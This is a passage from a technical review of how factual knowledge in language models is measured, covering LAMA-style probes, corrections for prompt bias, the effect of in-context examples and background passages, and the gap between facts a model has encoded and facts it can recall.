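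On the two LAMA sources that Poerner and colleagues combined, BERT-base scores 29.2 before filtering, 22.3 after the first filter and 20.2 after both. When they replaced each subject's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links, BERT-base scored 29.1 on the full set and 28.2 on the filtered one. The deleted facts were therefore hardly easier than the rest without the names, so it is unlikely that the original scores fell just because the remaining facts were harder.

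Tuned prompts keep most of their advantage on the filtered tests. Zhong and colleagues found that OptiPrompt raised BERT-base's score from 21.8 to 38.4 on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, a gain of 16.6 points, compared with 17.5 on the full test.

LAMA-UHN's filters leave common answers in place. Always giving the most common object scores 23.8 on LAMA-UHN, higher than on the full test and higher than BERT-base with the default prompts. OptiPrompt scores much higher, at 38.4, but many of the correct answers it adds may still be guesses of common objects. The filters also don't remove clues that a prompt can learn from training facts, such as the link between "football" in an organization's name and membership of FIFA.

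### Subtracting the prompt's preference

Instead of changing the test, a tester can try to remove the prompt's preference from the model's answers. Xu and colleagues run the model twice, once with the subject and once with a blank in its place. Each time they take the vector that the model computes for the missing object just before turning it into word probabilities. They subtract one vector from the other and let the model's output layer $E$ score the result:

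$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; E\big(V_{t(x)} - V_{t(\cdot)}\big)_y .$$

$V_{t(x)}$ is the vector with subject $x$ in prompt $t$, $V_{t(\cdot)}$ is the vector with the subject hidden, and $C$ is a list of answers of the right type. Because the output layer is essentially linear, this is close to dividing each answer's probability by its prompt-only probability. An answer's score therefore depends on how much the subject raises its probability rather than on how probable it is overall.

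For "Albanians is affiliated with the ___ religion", BERT-base predicts "Christian". Suppose it gives "Christian" 60% and "Muslim" 30%, and that the prompt without the subject gives them 90% and 5%. The subject has made "Christian" less probable and "Muslim" six times more probable, so the corrected answer is "Muslim". The correction does change BERT-base's answer to "Muslim". It also changes the model's answer for the developer of iChat from Intel to Apple, and for the developer of Digital Negative, an image format, from Intel to Adobe. The prompt "is developed by" may favor Intel.

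The table gives BERT-base's scores before and after the correction. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because here the model chooses only among answers of the right type.

| Prompts | WIKI-UNI before | After | LAMA before | After | LAMA-UHN before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.0 | 24.2 | 37.1 | 32.4 | 27.2 | 22.5 |
| LPAQA | 19.7 | 24.3 | 38.1 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 21.2 |
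| AutoPrompt | 20.6 | 24.7 | 43.9 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 22.1 |
| OptiPrompt | 23.1 | 25.7 | 49.7 | 34.1 | 39.8 | 23.1 |

Even before the correction, these scores help explain OptiPrompt's lead over the default prompts. Zhong and colleagues measured a lead of 17.5 points on LAMA with an open choice of words. When the answer must be of the right type, the lead is 12.6 points, so about five points probably came from asking for the right kind of word. On WIKI-UNI it is only 3.1 points. This breakdown is rough, because Xu and colleagues trained their own OptiPrompt vectors and the two tests use different facts, but it supports Cao and colleagues' view that much of the tuned prompts' lead comes from LAMA's uneven answers.

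Xu and colleagues also measured how often each prompt's favoured answer would be right if it were given for every subject. On LAMA, it would be right for 5.2% of the facts with the default prompts and 16.5% with OptiPrompt. The default prompts also strongly favour certain answers, but often not the ones that are correct in the test.

After the correction, OptiPrompt's lead on LAMA shrinks to 1.7 points with BERT-base but is still 6.4 points with BERT-large. Xu and colleagues treat the lost points as inflated accuracy. They found that, with the tuned prompts, up to about 90% of the answers that became wrong were for facts whose listed answer the prompt favored.

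That finding has another possible explanation, because the correction can also replace well-supported correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model gives French a 90% probability of being a man's native language and Italian 5%, while the prompt without his name gives them 80% and 2%. Adding the name raises the probability of Italian by a larger factor, so the corrected answer is Italian. When most people in a test speak French, a preference for French is useful, and removing it will lower the score somewhat even for a model that recalls many facts.

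Xu and colleagues tried to settle the matter by deleting every fact whose answer was one the prompt favoured. On the remaining LAMA facts, the correction improved scores by as much as 10.8 points for LPAQA's prompts. But the deleted facts are the ones on which the correction can lower scores, so we would expect an improvement under either explanation.

The gain on WIKI-UNI is more informative. With the default prompts, BERT-base improves from 20.0 to 24.2 without training facts or changes to its weights. A prompt's preference for certain answers can therefore hide correct answers as well as produce lucky ones. Some of this gain may still come from a better fit to the test, because the correction evens out the model's answers and WIKI-UNI's correct answers are evenly spread.

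Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, remove the preference through training. They add small trainable layers to the model and teach it to fill in LAMA-style facts. Whenever the subject is hidden, they also push up the entropy of the $k$ most probable answers,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal, so the model learns to have no favorite. With ordinary training, BERT-large named the correct object for 12.77% of facts with the subject hidden. With UniArk, that rate fell to 0.04%. The score with the subject present stayed the same (32.10 and 32.14 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall).

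The correct guesses without a subject thus weren't necessary for the score, and it would be a mistake to subtract 12.77 from 32.10 and treat the difference as knowledge. But the result doesn't prove that the model stopped guessing, because it may have learned to spread its answers only when the subject is blank and still favor the same answers as before when a subject is named.

### Guessing in newer models

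Xu and colleagues also applied their correction to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. With the default prompts, its score rose from 27.5 to 31.9 on WIKI-UNI, where answers are evenly distributed, and fell from 51.9 to 48.4 on LAMA, where they are not. The gain was about the same as BERT-base's and the loss was smaller, so the larger model seems to rely less, but still to some extent, on the answers that the prompt itself makes more likely.

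Names also influence models newer than BERT. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right and that researchers often use to study how models store knowledge. They judged that 510 of the answers, or 42%, probably rested on cues such as the form of a name. They also gave Llama 2 prompts about invented people, for whom there was nothing to recall. For over 2,000 made-up facts, the 13-billion-parameter version still kept the same answer among its top three across at least five paraphrases. A model that answers consistently when the wording changes may therefore be making the same guess each time.

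In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked the connections that carry information from the subject's name to later words and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Llama-3-8B answered 8,787 of 12,293 questions incorrectly. For 84% of these wrong answers, blocking the name changed the output less than it did for the average correct answer. Such answers were most common for obscure subjects, as one would expect if the model falls back on a general guess when it has little information about the subject. But some correct answers must also fall below that average, so a weak dependence on the name doesn't prove that the model guessed.

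The remaining wrong answers depended strongly on the subject. An example is Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, since the city is closely associated with him. Hiding the subject cannot expose such a guess, because the model makes it only when it sees the name.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to these errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 each SimpleQA question ten times. The models repeated an answer more often, and gave it higher confidence ratings, when it appeared in many of the same Wikipedia articles as the people or things in the question. This held even for wrong answers.

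Such associations are less useful when the wrong answers share them. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) had models with 572 million parameters choose among five answers. For an Iranian's birthplace, they drew the wrong options either at random from the relation's answers or from other large Iranian cities. The models did much worse when the wrong options were Iranian cities. With random options, the person's Persian-sounding name is often enough to identify the right one.

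In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) controlled for common answers more directly in 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They supplied the first token of an answer and let the model continue. In one comparison, the token began either the correct answer or a wrong one of the same type and prior probability. The models continued the correct answer more confidently, even when its first token had not been among their top candidates. A preference for common answers can't explain that difference, because the two answers were equally probable at the start. But without the answer key, the models rarely found the correct first token, because they preferred their own wrong one.

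## Adding examples or background text to the prompt

A tester can also add text before the prompt without changing its wording. Adding ten solved examples of the same relation raises BERT-large's score on the T-REx facts from 30.36 to 36.23, a gain of 5.87 points. Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage gives a much larger gain of 30.3 points.

### What ten solved examples add

In the 2021 paper that introduced WIKI-UNI, Cao and colleagues put ten examples before each prompt, each a randomly chosen fact about another subject. For instance, "Obama was born in Hawaii" and nine similar sentences might come before "Steve Jobs was born in ___". They left out any example whose object was the right answer, so BERT couldn't copy it. With the examples, 11.81% of BERT-large's answers changed from wrong to right and 5.94% from right to wrong, a net gain of 5.87 percentage points.

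Cao and colleagues argue that the examples mainly show what type of answer the tester wants. They defined types with Wikidata's classes, in which Chicago is a big city and a big city is a kind of city. For each relation, they used the narrowest class that covers more than 80% of the listed objects as the answer type. The table shows how the examples changed BERT-large's results on some relations.

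| Relation | Change in P@1 | Change in answers of the right type | Corrected answers that also changed type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | +43.37 | +84.16 | 100% |
| Position held | +36.88 | +80.26 | 91% |
| Work location | +26.10 | +70.55 | 85% |
| Continent | +10.87 | +51.18 | 97% |
| Place of birth | −6.25 | +4.34 | 14% |
| Member of | −14.67 | +16.45 | 95% |

For citizenship, every answer that the examples corrected also changed type. Ten sentences with country names in the blank's position make BERT less likely to answer with an adjective such as "Danish". For birthplaces, the examples changed the type of answer very little and lowered the score. Whenever they turned a right answer into a wrong one, they replaced the correct city with another city.

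Cao and colleagues also measured the right answer's rank among words of its own type. Suppose a model ranks "Danish" first, "Sweden" second and "Norway" third, and Norway is correct. If adding examples pushes "Danish" below both countries, Norway moves up to second place overall but is still the second-ranked country. Across LAMA, this in-type rank improved for 33.05% of the facts, stayed the same for 35.47% and worsened for 31.47%. These counts could hide an improvement near the top, but the average of one divided by the in-type rank, which gives the top places the most weight, also barely changed, from 0.491 to 0.494.

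So the examples helped BERT-large answer with a country, but didn't help it choose the right one. The gain can still reveal stored facts. If Norway was already BERT's highest-ranked country and only "Danish" ranked above it, removing "Danish" exposes an association the model already had. But that association may be a guess, and in-type rank can't distinguish a guess from a stored fact.

RoBERTa-large gained about as much, from 23.65 to 29.78, but on different relations. Examples raised its score on "member of" by 31.03 points but lowered BERT-large's by 14.67. Without examples, 68% of BERT-large's answers were of the right type, compared with 51% of RoBERTa-large's, so RoBERTa-large had more type errors to correct.

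Examples can also lead a model to take the answer from the subject's name, such as "Apple" from "Apple Watch". Cao and colleagues found that examples had this effect on BERT for a few relations, including "part of" and "applies to jurisdiction". A model can answer this way even if it has no stored facts about the product.

A more direct way to deal with wrong types is to rule them out. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, noticed that a version of BERT trained on 104 languages completes "X was born in ___" with years. Their remedy, typed querying, restricts the model to the objects listed for the relation, much as Elazar and colleagues did with ParaRel. Under a similar restriction in Xu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base scored 37.1 with the default prompts, compared with 31.1 when it could choose any word. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query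 Language Models?*, gave BERT-base ten random examples instead and got 36.5. The two experiments differ in their details, but the similar scores with examples and with restricted answers are consistent with the idea that examples mainly indicate the type.

### When an example contains the answer

Adolphs and colleagues also reported a larger gain for BERT-large than Cao and colleagues did. Its score rose from 32.5 to 42.1 with ten random examples, and to 44.8 with examples whose subjects were similar to the one in the question. They attribute the gain to the examples making ambiguous questions clearer. The goalkeeper Manuel Neuer played for both Bayern Munich and Germany, so "Neuer plays for ___" has two good answers, and adding "Ronaldo plays for Portugal" shows that the tester wants the country.

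Some of their largest gains fit this explanation. LAMA's religion prompt, "X is affiliated with the Y religion", calls for an adjective such as "Islamic", but the answer key uses nouns such as "Islam". One example raised the score on that relation by 51.0 points.

However, Adolphs and colleagues excluded only the tested subject from the examples, so the right answer could still appear in them. For continents, Antarctica is correct for 72% of the facts, so five random examples include at least one Antarctica with probability $1 - 0.28^5$, or 99.8%. With five examples, BERT-large gained 55.8 points on this relation. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, where the examples never contained the right answer, ten examples added only 10.87 points.

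Copying probably explains much of the difference, but the lower figure is also biased. When the right answer is Antarctica, all ten of Cao and colleagues' examples name other continents, which may steer the model away from the right answer. A fair estimate for continents would therefore lie between the two figures.

Similar examples are even more likely to contain the answer. Rodmarton is a village in England, but BERT-large's top answer for "Rodmarton is a ___" is "farmer", at 3.9%. When "Nantmor is a village" comes first, BERT-large gives "village" 75.5%. When a random example about an airport comes first, it gives "town" 16.9% and "village" 14.7%. The result with the airport example is better evidence that BERT associates Rodmarton with a settlement, because that example contains neither "town" nor "village". But the ending "-ton" may be enough to suggest an English place.

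Examples lowered the score on relations where answers rarely repeat and the prompt is already clear. With ten random examples, BERT-large's score fell from 74.5 to 67.6 on the two capital relations and from 16.1 to 11.5 on a separate set of birthplaces.

### Fifty pairs and no words for the relation

Adolphs and colleagues found that BERT-large did almost as well when they dropped the sentences and gave it bare pairs separated by semicolons. Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, built a whole method on this idea. They objected that a prompt's wording can give away part of the answer. Asking which position someone "is elected" to, for example, rules out professor. Their prompts contain only pairs of subjects and objects, followed by the subject in question:

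$$\sigma(x, r) = x_1\, y_1\, x_2\, y_2 \dots x_n\, y_n\, x.$$

To find Einstein's year of birth, the tester writes "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and lets the model continue. Accuracy rose and became steadier with more example pairs, and Khan and colleagues chose 50. They tested 49 open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Pythia, on 20,000 facts from 50 relations.

They compared the pairs with hand-written and mined prompts from Jiang and colleagues' collection, using four models and 12 relations. A free answer counted as correct if it contained the listed object. In the multiple-choice version, the model chose among 100 objects.

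| Way of asking | Free answer | Choice of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mined prompts | 32% | 50% |
| Hand-written prompts | 45% | 71% |
| 50 pairs | 61% | 78% |

All 100 options come from the same relation, so showing the model what type of answer to give can't help it choose. The gain over hand-written prompts shrinks from 16 points to 7, which suggests that more than half of it came from showing the type and format of the answer. But the multiple-choice scores also have less room to rise. With free answers, the pairs removed 29% of the errors that the hand-written prompts left. With multiple choice they removed 24%, so by this measure they kept most of their advantage.

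The prompts in this comparison had no examples, so the gain doesn't show that removing the relation's wording helps. Khan and colleagues tested this on one relation, a program's original broadcaster, by putting words for the relation back between the members of each pair. Accuracy was about the same, and slightly lower for some models. With 50 examples, the wording had almost no effect.

Pairs must indicate the relation as well as the type of answer, because the same type can fit several relations. Peter Grünberg, a German physicist, was born in 1939 and won the Nobel Prize in 2007. When Khan and colleagues gave Llama2-7B the single pair "Albert Einstein 1879" and then Grünberg's name, it continued with 2007, his prize year. When they gave it four laureates with their birth years first, it continued with 1939. When Khan and colleagues changed three of the four years to false ones, it went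 back to 2007.

Examples with false years work when the prompt also says "was born in", because those words identify the relation and the examples only have to show that the answer should be a year. Without those words, the model can identify the relation only by matching the example pairs with facts it has stored, so true years work better than false ones.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a list of 200 laureates with their birth years and replaced 40 of the laureates with invented people. This barely affected the probabilities the model assigned to the other laureates' years. Those probabilities fell sharply when they instead gave 40 real laureates false years. The false years are evidence that the list does not contain birth years, while the invented people carry no information about the relation. The false years may also have lowered the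 probabilities by marking the text as unreliable.

*Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge* (2023) also reports that the model performed better with examples it could already answer correctly than with examples it couldn't. Each prompt contained only five examples, so there were fewer that the model could answer to make up for those it couldn't.

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, proved that a small network can use pairs in this way. Their network has a fixed store of facts and receives two pairs followed by a new subject, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, s_3$. It first has to find the relation $r$ for which

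$$r(s_1) = a_1 \quad \text{and} \quad r(s_2) = a_2,$$

and then produce $r(s_3)$. Suppose Alice was born in New York and works in Boston, Bob was born in Chicago and works in San Francisco, and Jack was born in Boston and works in New York. After "Alice, New York, Bob, Chicago, Jack", the right continuation is Boston. Boston and New York are both cities, so the type of answer doesn't settle the matter.

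The design rules out the other explanations for a higher score. Each relation gives every subject a different answer, so no answer is more common than another, and the example pairs never include the one being tested. Training changed only how the network combined the words in its input, not the stored facts. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. This proves that examples can cue stored facts. It doesn't prove that large models use examples this way, because Huang and colleagues built the fact store by hand for the proof and trained the network to name the relation before answering. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) treats the same task as harder than answering a question that names the relation, such as one about a person's city of birth.

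Khan and colleagues' scores probably still include guesses. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, got 33.4% of the multiple-choice questions right across the 50 relations, whereas random choice would get 1%. For some relations, the answer is easy to guess from the subject's name. One asks for a species' parent group, which is often the first word of its Latin name, and 50 examples would make that pattern clear. Examples also show which answers are common, and Khan and colleagues did not control for that.

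The method also measures whether a model can relate two entities correctly without being given the relation in words. As they point out, a model that continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has connected Germany with Berlin in the right way, but it may not connect that link with the word "capital". To answer a question asked in words, the model needs both connections.

### Giving BERT a passage

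Unlike the examples in these experiments, which are about other subjects, a background passage can be about the subject being queried. Petroni and colleagues compared four kinds of passage in the 2020 paper that the score of 62.6 comes from.

The oracle context is the Wikipedia text that LAMA supplies with each fact, cut to at most five sentences. The retrieved passage is the first paragraph that a search program finds on Wikipedia. The machine-written text is five sentences that a separate language model, trained on news, generated in response to the question. The misleading passage is the oracle context for another fact of the same relation, so it describes the wrong subject and contains a plausible wrong answer.

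| Text added | T-REx facts | Capitals | Birth dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 74.5 | 1.4 |
| Misleading | 31.8 | 74.5 | 1.4 |
| Machine-written | 31.1 | 71.3 | 1.4 |
| Retrieved | 43.1 | 81.2 | 43.1 |
| Oracle | 62.6 | 91.1 | 98.1 |

On the birth dates, which come from a smaller LAMA source, BERT-large gets almost none right without added context and almost all right with the oracle context. A better prompt is very unlikely to have uncovered that many stored dates, so BERT must be getting them from the passage.

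The misleading passage does little harm, but only if the tester keeps it separate from the prompt. BERT's input can include a special marker between two pieces of text. When Petroni and colleagues left it out, the misleading passage lowered BERT's score by 12.4 points. They suspect the marker matters because BERT was also trained to judge whether one piece of text follows another. On T-REx, BERT classified 14% of the misleading passages as belonging with the prompt, compared with 94.5% of the oracle contexts. RoBERTa, which had no such training, was more easily misled.

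The machine-written text was harder for BERT to ignore, because BERT classified 97% of it as belonging with the prompt. Adding the text corrected 7.0% of the T-REx answers and spoiled 8.2%. One question was about the position of Giacomo Tedesco, an Italian footballer who played in midfield. The news model wrote that he could play "fullback, wing or centre", and BERT answered "fullback". Even the corrected answers are poor evidence about BERT, since the facts may come from the news model's weights (newer models can write such text themselves).

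### How much of the gain is reading

Petroni and colleagues counted how often an added passage changed an answer for better or worse, and checked whether the passage contained the right answer. The oracle contexts corrected 34.0% of the T-REx answers and spoiled 3.6%, a net gain of 30.4 points. Passages containing the answer contributed 29.1 points of that gain (32.6 corrected minus 3.5 spoiled), and passages without it contributed the other 1.3.

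Cao and colleagues found the same pattern with retrieved passages. For the 45.30% of facts whose passage contained the answer, BERT-large's score rose 29.30 points, from 34.83 to 64.13. For the rest, it fell 2.11 points, from 25.37 to 23.26. RoBERTa gained 24.10 points in the first group and lost 4.23 in the second.

BERT may already have stored some of the facts in the passages, so the gain from adding a passage can't be used to estimate how many facts were missing from its weights. A passage that names someone's country would correct many of the citizenship answers that a better prompt also corrects, whether or not BERT had stored the country.

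The score of 62.6 is also not an upper limit on what BERT knows, because BERT can get the form of an answer wrong even when the answer is in the prompt. For example, interleukin 6, a molecule in the immune system, is listed as a subclass of "protein". The oracle context contains that word, but BERT still gives "proteins" a probability of about 50% and "protein" about 22%.

Cao and colleagues masked the answer wherever it appeared in the passages to see what else the passages contribute. BERT-large scored 30.36 with the prompt alone, 41.44 with full passages, and 35.66 with masked ones, so almost half of the gain remained when the answer was hidden.

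Cao and colleagues then checked whether BERT could fill in the masked word from the rest of the passage. It could in 60.23% of cases, and in those cases masked passages raised the score by 21.24 points. In the other cases, the gain was 6.99 points. They call the larger gain implicit leakage, because the answer can still be inferred from the remaining text. A passage about Denmark with the country's name masked may still mention Copenhagen and the Danish parliament.

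In an example from Petroni and colleagues, BERT answers "engineering" when asked which field Allan Sandage worked in. When the prompt also includes a retrieved passage about variable stars in another galaxy, BERT answers "astronomy" with near certainty. A reader who had never heard of Sandage would give the same answer based on the passage.

But a masked Wikipedia passage closely resembles BERT's training material, so it may also help BERT recall a stored fact. If BERT restores "California" in a masked passage about Steve Jobs, it may have recalled the fact or inferred the state from the other words. Cao and colleagues' test treats both as leakage. Calderon and colleagues instead use a fact's original context to test whether a model has stored it.

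RoBERTa was also trained on Wikipedia, yet masked passages raised its score only from 23.65 to 24.44. This small gain suggests that cues from familiar text are not a strong and general aid to recall.

A passage can also help by narrowing the range of guesses. The passage retrieved for Tedesco says that he and his brothers are footballers but doesn't give his position. With this passage, BERT changes its answer from "center" to "midfielder", which is correct. "Midfielder" is also the most common answer for that relation, so the mention of football could have been enough to produce it.

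### Telling reading, form and recall apart

Text added to a prompt can supply the answer, show what form the answer should take, or cue an answer the model has stored. Only the third effect is evidence of recall by itself, although showing the right form can also allow the model to produce a stored answer. These effects respond differently to three changes in the test.

| Effect of the added text | Allow only answers of the right type | Make the added facts false | Give the subject an invented name throughout |
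|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the answer | Gain remains | Model gives the false answer | Gain remains |
| Shows the form | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Right type, but correct only by chance |
| Cues a stored answer | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain disappears |

Typed querying is the test for form. To separate reading from recall, researchers usually replace the answer in the passage with a false one. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) measures the result as

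$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{passage})}{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{passage})}.$$

If $Y$ rises sharply after the replacement, the model is copying from the passage. If $Y$ barely changes, the answer depends mostly on the weights.

The swap shows where an answer came from in one prompt, but not whether the model has stored the fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran it on 31 open models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the real one, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital to the false one in 0.0% of cases with this wording, but in 95.0% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead.

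The model had clearly stored most of these capitals, although the first wording alone would suggest it had stored none. Following a false passage is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than resisting one is of storage, unless the true answer is also the obvious guess. As a necessary check, Fouilhé and colleagues also tested each model without a false statement. Even without one, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights named none of the tested books' authors, so they had no stored answer for the false one to override.

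Swapping the answer doesn't work for a masked passage, which has no answer to replace. A tester could instead change the subject's name throughout the prompt and passage, for example by replacing a real Italian's name with an invented Italian one. If the model still gave the right birthplace, the other words or the sound of the name would be enough to explain it. If the model was right only with the real name, it would probably be using a stored fact about the person.

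Passages still help newer models. *KScope* (2025) reports that supporting text made consistently correct answers more common for every model and dataset it tested, although it sometimes also led to more random guessing, as with Gemma models on Natural Questions. This comparison doesn't separate reading from recall, because when a passage contains the answer, a model can reply correctly by using the passage, whether or not the fact is also in its weights.

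## Facts that current models store but fail to recall when asked

Calderon and colleagues measured the elicitation gap in current models by comparing how often a model completes a fact in its original Wikipedia context with how often it answers ordinary questions about the same fact.

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. They asked 13 Google and OpenAI models every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, collecting about 4.5 million responses. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the open answers. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160.

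### Ten questions about one fact

One of the facts is about Love and Money, a Scottish band from the 1980s. According to Wikipedia, three former members of Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band comes first in the article, so it is the subject and Paterson is the object.

Two tasks test whether a model has encoded the fact. In the first, the model receives the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and continues it. In the second, it receives the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Calderon and colleagues added the second task because a model trained to chat may continue the sentence reasonably without stating the fact. They turned thinking off for both tasks because a model that reasons first might work out an answer it hasn't stored.

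Four questions test recall without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one worded much like the article and one more conversational. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians, in the same two styles. The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

If $c_q$ of the eight responses to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is

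$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

which leaves out refusals and answers that are only partly right. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. For a fact $f$ with encoding tasks $E_f$ and recall questions $Q_f$, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5.$$

A model has encoded a fact if it passes either of the two encoding tasks, but it knows the fact only if it answers all four recall questions correctly.

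### The five knowledge profiles

These definitions sort facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each one.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-4.1 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 61.6 | 72.2 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
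| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 encodes 95.3% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro 98.1%. Without thinking, GPT-5 fails to recall 33.7% of all the facts even though it encodes them, and Gemini-3-Pro fails to recall 25.8%. The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%, but the table supports the 26–34% given in the results section, which Calderon and colleagues also used in their August 2026 summary.

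In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that the model fails to encode falls from 85.2% at one billion parameters to 23.1% at 27 billion. But the share it encodes and can't recall directly rises from 13.5% to 40.2%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling mainly improves what a model stores, and that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models.

GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5 and encodes about the same share of facts, yet it recalls slightly more of them without thinking. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to think before answering, so some of its recall failures may come from testing it with thinking effort set to zero.

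### How much of the gap the definitions create

Some gap would appear even if a model were equally good at every question. Suppose it passes each one independently with probability 0.9. Then

$$P(\text{encoded}) = 1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99, \qquad P(\text{known}) = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

About 34% of the facts would count as encoded but not recalled, almost exactly GPT-5's figure, even though this imaginary model has no special difficulty with recall. Suppose instead that the model answers every question correctly on 90% of the facts and fails every question on the rest. Both rates would then be 90%, and the gap would disappear. Real answers fall between these two cases, because a model that can answer one question about a fact is more likely to answer another.

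For encoded facts that a model failed to recall, Calderon and colleagues report whether it failed the direct questions, the reverse questions or both. This breakdown shows how much the strict rule for knowing matters. The table combines it with their other results to show how many encoded facts a model would miss under different rules. In every row, the model must pass both wordings of a question.

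| What counts as recall, without thinking | GPT-5 misses | Gemini-3-Pro misses | GPT-4.1 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing both directions, as in the paper | 35.4% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Passing the reverse questions | 26.0% | 18.8% | 22.6% |
| Passing the direct questions | 17.0% | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| Passing either direction | about 9% | about 6% | about 7% |

The direct questions match the encoding tasks most closely because they have the same answer. Counting only those questions would cut the share of missed facts by about half, and accepting a pass in either direction would cut it by about three quarters.

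Requiring a model to pass both the direct and reverse questions lowers its pass rate because success in one direction only weakly predicts success in the other. GPT-5 passes the direct questions for 83.0% of encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74.0%. It passes both for 64.6%, close to the 61.4% expected if the two were independent.

The effect of requiring both wordings is harder to judge. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference between the pass rates for the two styles. But a model can have equal pass rates on two wordings while passing on different facts, as Faghih and colleagues' results with reworded questions showed. GPT-5 fails at least one of the two direct wordings for 17.0% of encoded facts. With a single direct question, its average failure rate on encoded facts would be between 8.5%, if it never fails both wordings, and 17.0%,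 if it always fails both together.

The encoding rule, by contrast, is lenient, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks. A fully matched comparison would also have to use a single encoding task, which would lower the encoding rate and shrink the gap further. There is still a reasonable case for the lenient rule, because if a model reliably completes a fact in one context, failing in another doesn't show that the fact is missing from its weights.

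Sampling luck explains little of the gap. When Calderon and colleagues raised the passing score from above 0.5 to above 0.99, so that a single wrong response meant failure, GPT-5 still encoded about 91% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro about 95%. If the stricter score applied only to encoding and not to recall, the gap would still be at least 29 points for GPT-5 and 22 for Gemini-3-Pro. These checks changed only the passing score, not the rule that one success is enough for encoding and four are necessary for knowing.

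Faulty questions also add to the gap, because one bad recall question is enough to make a fact count as unknown. Calderon and colleagues reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. They then checked 50 facts on which three of the four models made mistakes and found three errors. Bad questions therefore probably account for only a small part of the failures.

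A substantial part of the published gap thus comes from the definitions, but even with direct questions, there are some facts that a model can complete but can't recall. In Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals, a small model learned facts it could not have guessed, then failed to recall them when asked in an unfamiliar form, which also makes a real difference plausible.

### Reverse questions and multiple choice

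A model trained on "A is B" often fails when asked "What is B?", a problem researchers call the reversal curse. Both encoding tasks test only whether a model can produce the object, so they can miss this problem. A model that completes the passage with "Bobby Paterson" can name the bassist when given the band, but it may not be able to name the band when given the bassist. If it never stored the link in that direction, its failure on the reverse question is a failure of encoding.

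Calderon and colleagues use the multiple-choice questions to argue against this explanation. The table gives the percentage of encoded facts for which each model passed both wordings.

| Model | Open answer: direct | Open answer: reverse | Multiple choice: direct | Multiple choice: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.9 | 81.2 | 97.4 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 85.1 | 92.0 |

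With open answers, every model does worse on reverse questions, though the difference for Gemini-2.5-Flash is only 1.5 points. With multiple choice, nine of the 13 models do better on reverse questions. The other four, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemma3-1B, score 0.3 to 6.5 points lower. Calderon and colleagues reason that if the models lacked the reverse link, they should struggle with reverse questions in both formats. They conclude that the reversal curse is a recall problem.

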